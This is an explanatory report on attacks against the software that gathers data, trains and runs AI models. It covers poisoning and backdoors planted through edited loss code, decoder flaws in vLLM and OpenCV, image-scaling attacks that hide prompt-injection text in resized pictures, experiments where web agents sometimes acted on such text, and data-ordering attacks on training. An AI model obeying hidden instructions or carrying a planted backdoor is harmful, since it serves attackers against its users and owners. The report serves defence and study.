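# Attacks on the parts of an AI system that gather data, learn and decide

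## The parts that gather data, learn and decide, and how each can be attacked

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a trained model and the software around it. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. It needs separate programs to collect the examples it learns from, to adjust its weights until its outputs are good enough, and then to run it on new inputs and act on the outputs. An attacker who gains control of any of these programs can change what the system does, even if every training example is genuine.

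Adversarial machine learning, a large research field, studies a different problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. For example, an attacker might slip false examples into the training set or craft an input that the model gets wrong. They count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. They leave attacks on the platform underneath the model to ordinary cybersecurity.

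The software has three parts. The data-gathering component fetches, decodes, resizes or samples data for the model, in training and in use. The learning component turns data into weights. The decision component runs the trained model on an input and turns the result into an answer or an action. Writers sometimes call these parts processing units, but they are different from the graphics processing units (chips) that many models run on.

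### From an uploaded photo to a decision

A company that runs a photo-sharing website, for example, has to decide whether each new photo may go public. It has an archive of old uploads that its moderators marked "allow" or "block", and it wants a model that will do the same for new ones.

The data-gathering component first copies photos and labels from the archive. Some kinds of banned picture are rare there, so it also fetches images from public web addresses, and an outside firm labels them. Because the archive is mostly holiday snaps, the component then samples the photos, keeping all the blocked ones and only a fraction of the others.

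Each photo is a compressed file. A decoder reads the file's header, which contains the width, height and compression method, and unpacks the rest into a grid with three numbers (red, green and blue) for every pixel. The component then shrinks the grid to the size the model accepts. At 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers per photo. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a survey from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists other preparation steps, such as rescaling the numbers to a common range and adding rotated or blurred copies to enlarge a small collection.

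The learning component's sampler then draws the prepared photos in small groups, called batches, and the training code performs four operations on each batch. First, in the forward pass, it runs the photos through the current model to get a prediction for each. It then computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Next, it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. Finally, an optimiser moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

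A toy model with a single weight *w* shows the arithmetic. Let *x* measure how red a photo is, and let the model's probability that the photo should be blocked be *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)). Moderators have blocked a photo with *x* = 2. If *w* starts at 0, the forward pass gives *p* = 0.5. The usual loss for a photo whose right answer is "block" is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 here. The gradient is (*p* − 1)*x* = −1, so a larger *w* would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the update gives *w* = 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1. On the next pass, *p* is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. Real training code repeats this process many times for millions or billions of weights.

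The training loop lowers whatever number the loss function returns, whether or not that number is correct. Someone who can edit that function can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, without changing any photos.

When the loss stops falling, the company measures the error on photos that it kept out of training, and the training code saves the weights to a file. Later, usually on another machine, that file is loaded by an inference server, the program that holds a trained model in memory and answers requests to it. Loading involves deserialisation, the rebuilding of a program's objects from a saved file or a network message.

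When a stranger uploads a photo, the data-gathering component decodes and resizes it just as it did the training photos. The decision component then runs one forward pass, with no loss and no update, and gives the photo a score of 0.93 for "block". The company refuses anything above 0.8 and publishes the rest, so the site refuses the photo. The data-gathering component is more exposed in use than in training, because in use it handles files from anyone instead of only files the company chose.

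### Application, process and library

The parts that gather data, learn and decide are all programs, and an attacker can exploit a program through its own rules, its running state, or code that somebody else wrote.

The application is the program built around the model, including its interfaces, accounts and rules. Suppose the page where moderators set the 0.8 threshold does not check who is logged in. Any user who finds the page can raise the threshold to 1, and the site will publish everything, even though the model still returns 0.93 for the offending photo. Adding a permission check fixes this without retraining the model.

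A process is a running program, together with its memory, permissions and open network connections. An intruder who already has access to the server might overwrite the threshold, or some of the weights, in the process's memory. The code and the model file on disk are unchanged, so inspecting them will not reveal the attack. Restarting the program removes the change, but the intruder can return and make it again.

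Libraries are code written by others that a program calls, and the ones it needs are its dependencies. The photo service calls one library to decode images, another to resize them, and a much larger one to train and run the model. An attacker could take over the account of the person who maintains the resizing library and publish a new version that also copies passwords off the machine. The company would then install the malicious version in its next routine update. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target by corrupting software or a model that the target gets from someone else.

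An attack that enters through one of these parts can spread beyond it. A vulnerability in a library can let an attacker take over the whole server process and run commands on the company's machine with the server's permissions. Security engineers call this remote code execution.

They also sort the damage under three headings. Confidentiality fails when private uploads or the model's weights leak, integrity when the site publishes a photo it should have refused, and availability when the server hangs and uploads pile up. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, place eleven kinds of damage under these headings. They single out system compromise because an attacker who compromises the system can then violate all three. Vassilev and colleagues say "privacy" where most security engineers would say "confidentiality". For generative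 models, which produce text or images, they add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

### Bad records or bad code

Data poisoning and adversarial examples can both succeed while every program in the photo service works as its programmers intended. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples. An attacker could bribe someone at the labelling firm to mark banned images "allow" whenever they have a small logo in the corner, and a model trained on those labels may learn that the logo means "allow". An attacker uses an adversarial example against a model already in use. They change a banned photo so slightly that a person notices no difference, but the score drops from 0.93 to 0.10. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite the classic demonstration, in which a change like this made a model label a picture of a panda "gibbon".

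The company can tell such attacks from attacks on the software by whether it has to repair its records or the code that handles them. After poisoning, it has to find and correct the false labels, then train again with the same code. One common remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training set, so the records change there too. After the incident with the threshold page, the company edits its code, and after the incident with the resizing library, it replaces the library and the stolen passwords, without having to change the photos in either case.

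A malicious photo file is harder to classify. Its header might state a small width and height while the file contains far more pixel data than those dimensions allow. A correct decoder checks for this mismatch and rejects the file, but a faulty one reserves memory for the small picture and writes past the end of it, over whatever else the process stores there. The process may crash, making it unavailable, or a skilled attacker may be able to make it run the surplus bytes as instructions.

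The attack arrived as data, through the same upload button as ordinary photos, but the fault was in the decoder's code. Deleting the photo doesn't fix that fault, and another file built the same way will work just as well. Correcting the decoder makes all such files harmless. That correction doesn't help with a mislabelled photo, because the model will still learn the wrong lesson from it even if the decoder works perfectly.

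Sometimes a company must repair more than one part of the system. If someone has tampered with the training code, the company must fix the code and discard the weights it produced, even though nobody altered the photos. Images from the web can also require two repairs. Vassilev and colleagues note that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and that an attacker can buy one of the domains and swap the content. The company must then remove the bad images and fix its downloader, which should have compared each file with a published fingerprint, as they recommend.

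The test is even harder to apply to language models. Suppose the service replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the caption as well as the picture. Vassilev and colleagues observe that such models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so a caption can contain an order to approve the photo, an attack called prompt injection. The company can delete the caption, but the model, unlike the decoder, has no faulty line of code to correct. The company can instead change the design by treating the model as an untrusted part and limiting what its answer can trigger.

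### Where published taxonomies put these parts

ENISA's 2020 survey starts with the things an organisation has to protect. It follows a model through twelve stages, from defining a business goal to assessing the results, and sorts these assets into six categories: data, model, actors, processes (meaning activities, not running programs), environment and tools, and artefacts. It lists threats separately. This suits someone drawing up an inventory but is less useful after an incident. If a photo crashes a decoder, for example, the inventory includes the photo as data and the decoder as a tool, whichever was at fault. ENISA expected the mapping of assets to need more time to mature.

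The NIST vocabulary classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls. For predictive models, such as photo classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. One of these, "source code control", affects the learning component. It is the ability to modify the learning algorithm's code, such as its random number generator or third-party libraries. They say an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, particularly when a company outsources training. Their list of four capabilities for generative models omits source code control, although the programs that train chatbots also depend on libraries. They acknowledge that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, and they cite studies that favour securing everything together, but they count a supply-chain attack as part of their subject only if it exploits the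 statistical properties of machine learning.

Kiribuchi and colleagues found the NIST scheme repetitive, since one attack can appear in it under several goals, and sorted by technique instead. Their eleven types are:

- extraction of a model through repeated queries
- inference of facts about the training data
- model poisoning
- data poisoning
- evasion, which means the use of adversarial examples
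- inputs that make a model waste time and energy
- theft of the prompts behind generated images
- prompt injection
- code injection
- fine-tuning (further training) that strips out a model's safeguards
- rowhammer, which flips bits in memory chips by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly

The guide covers some attacks on software. Model poisoning includes tampering with the training program, and code injection means executable code hidden in a saved model. But the guide assumes that general cybersecurity is already in order and excludes standard flaws unless they interfere with AI-specific processes. This keeps it short, and leaves out attacks such as a compromised resizing library that only steals passwords.

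*ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, has a broader scope. It catalogues attacks on AI systems under sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's goals at successive stages. Fourteen of these come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, which counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. ATLAS therefore includes conventional intrusions as well as statistical attacks. Because it is organised by the attacker's goals rather than the system's parts, an engineer who wants to know what can go wrong with a decoder has to look under several tactics.

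ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as working in research, "Demonstrated" as succeeding in a red-team exercise (a staged attack) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by a real attacker in a real incident. The table shows which label each of five attacks on the photo service would get.

| Attack on the photo service | Vassilev and colleagues | Kiribuchi and colleagues | MITRE |
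|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers mark banned photos "allow" | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning (Realized) |
| Altered pixels lower a banned photo's score | Evasion | Evasion | Evade AI Model (Realized) |
| An intruder edits the loss function | Backdoor poisoning, through source code control | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model (Demonstrated) |
| A saved model contains hidden code | Model poisoning by a supplier | Code injection | Embed Malware (Realized) |
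| A photo exploits a faulty decoder | Out of scope | Out of scope, unless it disturbs an AI-specific process | Supply-chain compromise, "Data", if the photo arrives in a dataset (Realized) |

The boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. The NIST report's passage on model poisoning mentions suppliers who add malicious code to a model, although Kiribuchi and colleagues see no counterpart to code injection in that report. MITRE's "Data" entry includes both poisoned examples and data that may "include traditional malware", so a single heading covers both answers to the repair test. "Poison AI Model" also covers direct edits to the weights and further fine-tuning, so you can't tell from the label how often anyone has tampered with training code in particular.

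Comparisons between these lists also go out of date. In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues named five attacks, including rowhammer, that they could not find in ATLAS. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a joint project with industry has helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. One phase of the project ended with the April 2026 release, and the project is continuing.

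## Collecting, decoding and resizing data

The photo service's data-gathering component has to fetch, decode and shrink each file before the sampler can schedule it for training. The known flaws in fetching and decoding are mostly ordinary programming mistakes with ordinary fixes. Resizing is harder to fix because an attacker can exploit it even when the code works as documented.

### A crawler that could flood a website

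In January 2025 the security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported a flaw in the crawler behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. One of ChatGPT's web interfaces accepted a list of links, and OpenAI's servers then opened every link at about the same moment. According to Flesch's advisory, which the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces, the code did not check for duplicate links, limit the length of the list, or limit the number of connections to any one website.

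Anyone could therefore use OpenAI's machines to flood a website with requests, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. Suppose an attacker sends one message containing 5,000 links of 40 characters each, all leading to a small newspaper's site. The message takes up about 200 kilobytes, but the newspaper's server would receive 5,000 requests. They would all come from OpenAI's addresses, so blocking the source would also shut out genuine ChatGPT users. Flesch scored the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, based entirely on availability because it neither exposes nor alters data. His demonstration sent only 50 requests, to a test address, so the effect on a real site is an extrapolation.

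Removing duplicates takes care, because one page can have many addresses that differ by a few characters, and a plain text comparison would treat them as different pages. Capping the length of the list and the number of connections per site is simpler, and would have stopped the flood even if the list contained duplicates. OpenAI instead disabled the interface, after which the demonstration no longer worked, according to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*. By then, Flesch had tried to report the problem through nine channels at OpenAI, Microsoft (which owns the servers) and Cloudflare (which runs the gateway in front of ChatGPT). He says the companies ignored or dismissed him until journalists picked up the story.

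The victim here is a third party, and the crawler's owner loses only some bandwidth, which may be why the missing limits went unnoticed. An attacker can also make a fetcher request addresses on its owner's private network that outsiders cannot reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* records a case in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, in versions before 0.14.1.

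### Flaws in image and video decoders

Many decoders are old libraries written in C or C++, languages that leave the programmer to check that data fits the memory set aside for it. AI systems built on these libraries inherit their bugs.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, were among the first to measure the problem. They counted the lines of code and dependencies in three popular frameworks (libraries for building and training neural networks). Caffe 1.0 had 127,000 lines of code and depended on 137 other libraries, TensorFlow 1.2.1 had 887,000 lines and 97 dependencies, and Torch7 had 590,000 lines and 48 dependencies. They then looked for flaws with conventional methods, mainly fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed files and watching for crashes. They also tried exploiting some of them in the sample applications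 that came with the frameworks.

They found dozens of flaws, fifteen of which received CVE numbers. All fifteen were in packages that the frameworks call, and eleven were in OpenCV, a computer-vision library that decodes images for Caffe and Torch. They classified twelve of the fifteen as flaws that make a program crash or hang, and the other three as overflows, which can corrupt the program's memory.

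One of the twelve flaws was in NumPy, a library for numerical work. A function that pads a list with extra values looped forever when it received an empty list, so a specially made sound file could hang a sample program that classifies city noises. The most serious flaw was an overflow in OpenCV's code for reading BMP images. The code set aside room for a table of 256 colours but copied as many colours as the file's header specified. Xiao and colleagues used this to take control of Caffe's sample image classifier and run commands remotely on its machine. They also argued, without reporting a demonstration, that an attacker could overwrite the classifier's answer in memory, turning "block" into "allow" without changing the model.

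OpenCV's developers confirmed the flaws and fixed many of them. One patch checks the stated width, height and total number of pixels against fixed limits before decoding starts. The affected versions are long obsolete, but the paper's point about fuzzing still matters. Fuzzing tools look for inputs that send a program down a new path through its code, and nearly every image takes the same path through a neural network. Fuzzing therefore suits decoders much better than the code that runs the model.

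OpenCV was also involved in a flaw that the maintainers of vLLM disclosed on 2 February 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-22778, let a stranger run commands on a server by sending it a link to a video. According to their advisory, reproduced in *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, vLLM downloaded the video and passed it to OpenCV. OpenCV contains its own copy of FFmpeg, a video library, in this case from the 5.1 series. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames, wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold.

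A second mistake made the first one much easier to exploit. Operating systems place the parts of a program at random positions in memory so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where those parts are. When vLLM received an image it could not read, the image library Pillow produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM sent that message to the client. The maintainers estimate that this address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

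A default installation of vLLM requires no password, and setting an access key did not help, because one route into the server processed the video before checking the key. Red Hat, which ships vLLM in its own products, rates the flaw critical in *CVE-2026-22778* because it leads to full compromise of the system. That would include the model's weights and whatever users were sending to it. Only servers running a video model were exposed, in versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knew of no exploitation on 3 February, according to its assessment in MITRE's public record, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026).

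MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the notice of the FFmpeg flaw, dates from 9 September 2025 and covers all versions before 8.0. vLLM's advisory came nearly five months later. A company that tracked only the packages it had installed by name would have had no reason to look for FFmpeg flaws, because FFmpeg came bundled inside OpenCV. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards for people who could not upgrade. A more general precaution is to decode files in a separate process with no network access and few permissions. This is somewhat slower, because the frames have to be passed between processes, but a flaw in the decoder no longer gives an attacker control of the whole server.

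A decoder can also run normally and still misrepresent a picture. Cameras often save a photo sideways with a tag for the rotation needed to display it upright, and a PNG image can mark some of its pixels as transparent. Debian's *CVE-2026-12491* describes a flaw in how vLLM handles both, which may give the model a sideways picture or one in which invisible pixels have become visible. A person who checks the file in an ordinary viewer sees a different picture. A decoder avoids this by applying the tag and placing transparent pictures on a fixed background before passing them on.

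### How a smaller copy can show a different picture

When the component shrinks a photo from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256, each pixel of the small copy stands for a 4-by-4 block of the original, and resizing methods differ in how many of those 16 pixels they read. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one and ignores the other 15. Bilinear sampling takes a weighted average of the four around the middle, unless the library smooths the picture first. Area averaging takes the mean of all 16.

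An attacker who knows which pixels the resizing method uses can leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a block has uniform brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the attacker wants the small copy to show 100 there. The table gives the smallest change that achieves this under each method.

| Method | Pixels read in the whole photo | Share | Pixels changed per block | Average brightness of the block afterwards |
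|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 65,536 of 1,048,576 | 6.25% | 1 | 193.75 |
| Bilinear, no smoothing | 262,144 of 1,048,576 | 25% | 4 | 175 |
| Area averaging | 1,048,576 of 1,048,576 | 100% | 16 | 100 |

With nearest-neighbour sampling, a person viewing the large photo sees a block that is 3% darker and perhaps slightly speckled, while the model receives a pixel half as bright as it should be. By doing this in every block, the attacker can choose the entire small picture. With area averaging, the block has to become as dark as the target, so the person sees the same picture the model receives and the attack fails.

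Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two lengths: the step from one sampling point to the next, which equals the shrinking ratio (here 4), and the width of the window averaged at each point, which is 1 pixel for nearest-neighbour and 2 for bilinear sampling. If the step is longer than the window, the pixels in the gaps have no influence. The share of pixels that count is (width ÷ step)², which drops quickly as photos get larger. For a photo 4,368 pixels wide shrunk to 224, the step is 19.5, so bilinear sampling reads about 1% of the pixels. Signal engineers call the effect of sampling too sparsely aliasing.

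They write the attack as a constrained optimisation. Let *S* be the large source picture that people should see, *T* the small target picture meant for the model, and Δ the changes to the pixels of *S*. The attacker then has to

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of *S* + Δ between 0 and 255. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes, which keeps the doctored picture close to the original. The constraint means that after shrinking no pixel may differ from the target by more than ε, a small tolerance. For the block in the table, with ε at zero, the smallest possible sum is 100² = 10,000 with nearest-neighbour sampling, 40,000 with bilinear sampling and 160,000 with area averaging.

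Shrinking a picture amounts to multiplying it by two fixed tables of weights, so finding the altered picture is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves routinely. The calculation doesn't involve the model. An ordinary adversarial example exploits the quirks of a particular model, but here any model that takes the small picture gets a clean image of the wrong thing. The attacker needs to know only the shrinking method and the output size. Quiring and colleagues point out that the common libraries offer only a handful of methods, so a few attempts will find the right one.

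Commercial services keep their settings private, but that is weak protection. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered these settings from models including GPT and Claude through ordinary queries. Such models cut each picture into square patches, and they miscount the cells of a coloured grid when the cell edges line up with the patch edges. The cell sizes at which accuracy drops sharply reveal the patch size and, with further tests, the resolution to which the service resizes its input.

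The attack works in training as well. Moderators label the full-size picture, but the model learns from the resized one, so an attacker can hide a backdoor's trigger in the resized picture, where no moderator will see it. As with a faulty decoder, the company has to change the code, because deleting one doctored photo does not stop the next. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind *Adversarial Preprocessing*, said in a TU Braunschweig press release (August 2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

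### Hidden instructions in pictures

When a model can read text in pictures, attackers can use resizing for prompt injection, which is more useful to them than making the model misidentify an animal. They alter a picture so that a sentence appears only in the smaller copy. The user uploads what looks like a harmless picture, and the model receives an instruction. According to *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits has shown that this works against AI products in actual use.

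Zeeshan and Satti's adaptive attack adds faint noise to a large picture, sends it to the model and computes a score that rewards success and penalises visible change. It then adjusts the noise and tries again, up to 50 times. They tested it on 20 pictures against one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for static attacks.

The paper's results section reports 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two versions of the search but describes no static attack, so readers cannot check the comparison in the abstract. The averages are also hard to reconcile. The faster version needed 23.4 rounds per success, and every round includes a query to the model, yet the paper reports only 12.47 queries per trial. The success rate also varied little between shrinking methods (86% to 92%), which is odd for an attack that is supposed to depend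 on the method. The noise may simply have confused the model, as ordinary adversarial examples do. The paper is reasonable evidence that doctored pictures easily misled Gemini 2.5 Flash, but weak evidence that resizing was the reason.

In a second, better-controlled study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to draw textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, whose light and dark areas form words. They combined 30 instructions with 10 scenes to make 300 test pictures, and fixed the set before querying any of the four closed models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model described every picture twice, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once shrunk to 64 by 64. Another model compared the descriptions with the hidden text. An attack counted as a success only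 if the model missed the text in the large version and found it in the small one.

When pictures were shrunk to 64 pixels a side, 58.75% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 41.08% for the strongest alternative, an existing generator that hides patterns in pictures. The advantage holds for all four models, but the size of the shrunken picture matters far more than the choice of generator. Attacks using the same pictures succeeded 17.68% of the time at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 (a common input size for older classifiers) and 5.60% at 336. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test and do not suggest that deployed models shrink pictures that far.

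They also placed the pictures on web pages and had two AI agents, which can click and type, use those pages. Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% with the baseline pictures, but took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. GPT-4o took such an action in 3.67% of cases, up from 1.67%. Most of the protection in this experiment came from the agents not acting on instructions they had detected.

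### Two pictures that become one

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of pictures that look different at full size but become identical, down to the last bit, once the software has shrunk them.

In area averaging, two neighbouring pixels with values 120 and 80 average to 100, and so do two pixels that are both 100. A stripe made of 120 and 80 pairs on a background of 100 is therefore visible in the large picture but disappears when the picture is shrunk by half. Bicubic sampling, a smoother method that reads more pixels, also has a pattern that disappears. At a ratio of two, the pattern is +1, −3, +3, −1 across four neighbouring columns, or any multiple of that. Some such pattern exists for every ratio, since a small picture has fewer numbers than a large one and cannot record every difference. However, a pixel can change by at most 255. For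 Lanczos sampling, another smooth method, the smallest such pattern at a ratio of two requires a change of 63,150, which is impossible.

Researchers examined 20 bicubic configurations for image models and found that 17 allow two different pictures to become identical after preprocessing. All 17 shrink pictures by a whole-number ratio, and the other three shrink them by a fractional ratio. The researchers then made 45 pairs of pictures for three open models. In one pair, the first picture has three marks on it and the second has two, so the right answer to a question about the number of marks depends on the picture. All 45 pairs came out of preprocessing identical, while none of 147 control attempts did. The researchers also measured the models' output scores on 18 of the pairs, and the difference within each pair was exactly zero. More training or reasoning cannot help a model tell the pictures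 apart, because the information that distinguishes them never reaches it.

The researchers wanted to test whether AI systems can tell when they have not seen something, and they attacked nobody. But a site's visitors see the full-size picture, so a banned symbol drawn in a pattern that vanishes on resizing could pass a moderation model that would have caught it if it were drawn plainly. This is hard to do with ordinary photos. The researchers first resized 200 benchmark pictures to a suitable ratio. Of these, 48 yielded an identical pair, and only eight of those pairs had clearly legible marks.

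### What the defences cost

Area averaging is the obvious first fix, and it takes little computation. At a ratio of 4 it reads 16 times as many pixels as nearest-neighbour sampling, but this is still far less work than running the model. Dealing with the effect on the model takes more work. A model trained on bilinearly resized images now receives slightly softer ones, so the company has to measure its accuracy again and may have to retrain it.

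Area averaging defeats attacks that hide a picture in the few pixels a careless resizing method reads, but not attacks that use coarse shapes, which are designed to survive averaging. In a separate test of defences, with 100 pictures on a smaller open model, Zhao and colleagues found that area averaging lowered the success rate only from 68% to 67%, and that blurring, compression and random masking did no better. Area averaging doesn't stop identical pairs either. Cakiroglu and colleagues could build them for the averaging filter at every ratio they managed to reconstruct.

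Companies that want to keep their resizing method can use a defence designed by Quiring and colleagues. It finds the pixels that the method will read and replaces their values with ones reconstructed from neighbouring pixels, which removes the attacker's message and leaves most of the photo unchanged. They report that it stops every variant of the attack, including attacks by someone who knows about the defence. That guarantee covers only the resizer. Their paper, *Adversarial Preprocessing*, treats the resizer and the model as separate targets, while the later *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack on both together. Most existing resizing defences failed against it.

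Instead of cleaning an image, a defender can try to detect the attack. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that simple tests reliably catch attacks that replace the whole downscaled image, even when the attacker adapts to them. The tests still perform strongly when an attack changes only a minor part of the image.

Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard to detect hidden text in pictures. It makes nine small versions of each picture, using three sizes and three shrinking methods, and rejects the picture if text appears consistently in them but not in the large version. On 70 attack pictures, it cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker retrained the generator once against the detector, ScaleGuard cut the rate on 40 new pictures from 42.5% to 15.0%.

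Those percentages depend heavily on the judge. A stricter judge, which required an exact match with the hidden text, put the undefended rate at 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7%. The detector rejected none of the 70 clean pictures in the first test, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. At that rate, a site with a million uploads a day would wrongly reject about 40,000 of them, which would be unacceptable. ScaleGuard also has to examine ten versions of every picture, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

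A simpler measure for chatbots is to show users the resized picture before sending it, so that they see what the model will see. This takes up a little screen space and works only if people look. It helps a person who uploads a picture found elsewhere, but not when an agent browses the web alone or when the uploader is the attacker. The photo service could similarly have its moderators label the small copies instead of the originals. They would then catch a hidden trigger in the training data, though they would be judging less detailed pictures.

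The remaining option is not to shrink pictures at all. Some newer models take pictures at their native resolution, and Cakiroglu and colleagues note that their attack can't be constructed in that case. Other attacks that need a shrinking step fail too. However, processing larger pictures takes more computation. A model that works in patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 patches to process in a 256-pixel picture and 4,096 in a 1,024-pixel one. A company that sets a maximum upload size to limit this computation must refuse larger files, because shrinking them to fit would bring back the step these attacks exploit.

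## The order in which training examples are fed to a model

Even after the photo service has prepared its photos correctly, an attacker can damage the model without altering or relabelling any of them, by changing which photos are batched together and which are used last in training.

Models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" refers to the random choice of batches. Computing the gradient over a million photos for every small step would take too long, so the training code estimates it by averaging the gradients for a batch of perhaps 32 photos. If each of *N* batches is equally likely to come next, the expected estimate is (1/*N*)(∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_N), which is exactly the gradient of the loss over the whole collection. The gradient from any one batch may point the wrong way, and although these errors tend to cancel over many steps, an attacker who picks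 the batches can prevent that.

Training software rarely checks that examples are chosen at random. The optimiser does the same arithmetic on any batch, so a skewed one produces no error message. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, studied thirteen machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found none that ran a standard set of statistical tests on its random-number generator. Most of the built-in tests check only that a given seed (the generator's starting value) produces the expected numbers. Strictly requiring random order would also obstruct legitimate work, because some developers order their data on purpose, for example from easy to hard. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that language models trained on data in such an order outperformed models trained on the same data in shuffled order.

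### Where an attacker can change the order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) lists five places where an attacker could change the order of training examples. Three are the operating system's file-handling code, the disk, and the storage manager that spreads a large collection's files over many machines. When the training code requests photo 17, malicious code in any of these can return photo 4,000 instead, with its correct label. The fourth, the sampler, is a more direct target because it produces the list of photo numbers. The fifth is the prefetch code, which loads the next few batches into memory while the model processes the current one and can release them in a different order. In a large project, separate teams or companies may run these parts.

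Comparing each file with a stored fingerprint detects only some attacks on the order of training examples. It would catch a disk that returns photo 4,000 when the sampler requests photo 17, but not a sampler that requests photo 4,000 instead of photo 17, because that file would match its fingerprint.

### Why the order changes the weights

Let θ be the weights, η the step size and L_j the loss on batch *j*. Each step subtracts η times the gradient, measured at the point where the previous step ended. Shumailov and colleagues rewrite *N* such steps in terms of the starting weights θ₁:

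θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σ_j ∇L_j(θ₁) + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇∇L_j(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁) + O(N³η³)

The term with η is the sum of every batch's gradient, so it doesn't depend on the order of the batches. The term with η² pairs each batch *j* with every batch *k* that came before it. Batch *k* has already moved the weights by −η∇L_k, and the second derivative ∇∇L_j gives the rate at which batch *j*'s gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the two batches replaces the product ∇∇L_j∇L_k with ∇∇L_k∇L_j, which is generally different.

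A model with one weight, θ, trained on two batches is enough to show the effect of order. The batches have losses L₁ = (θ − 1)²/2 and L₂ = 2(θ + 1)², θ starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

- **L₁ first.** The gradient θ − 1 is −1, so θ moves to 0.1. There the gradient of L₂, 4(θ + 1), is 4.4, and θ ends at 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34.
- **L₂ first.** The gradient is 4, so θ moves to −0.4. There the gradient of L₁ is −1.4, and θ ends at −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26.

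The expansion gives the same results. The first-order term is −0.1 × (−1 + 4) = −0.3 in either order. The second-order term is 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 when L₁ comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = +0.04 when L₂ comes first.

The gap persists if the training code keeps repeating one order. At the end of each pass, θ settles at about −0.74 if L₁ comes first and about −0.57 if L₂ comes first. The combined loss is lowest at −0.6. The last batch in each pass pulls θ towards its own minimum.

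One pass over 50,000 photos in batches of 32 has about 1,560 steps and 1.2 million pairs of batches, so small contributions can add up. But the terms left out of the expansion grow with (Nη)³, so it is accurate only while Nη is small. The expansion explains why order matters, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Sorting examples with a second model

Calculating the second-order term directly takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues use the loss as a stand-in, since examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients. Their attacker also cannot see the company's model, and so trains a smaller model, called a surrogate, on the same batches as they pass to it.

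During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), the attacker only collects examples. After that, the attacker uses the surrogate model to estimate each example's loss and sorts the examples by loss. The order can run from low to high, run from high to low, or alternate between the low and high halves of the list, working inwards from the ends or outwards from the middle.

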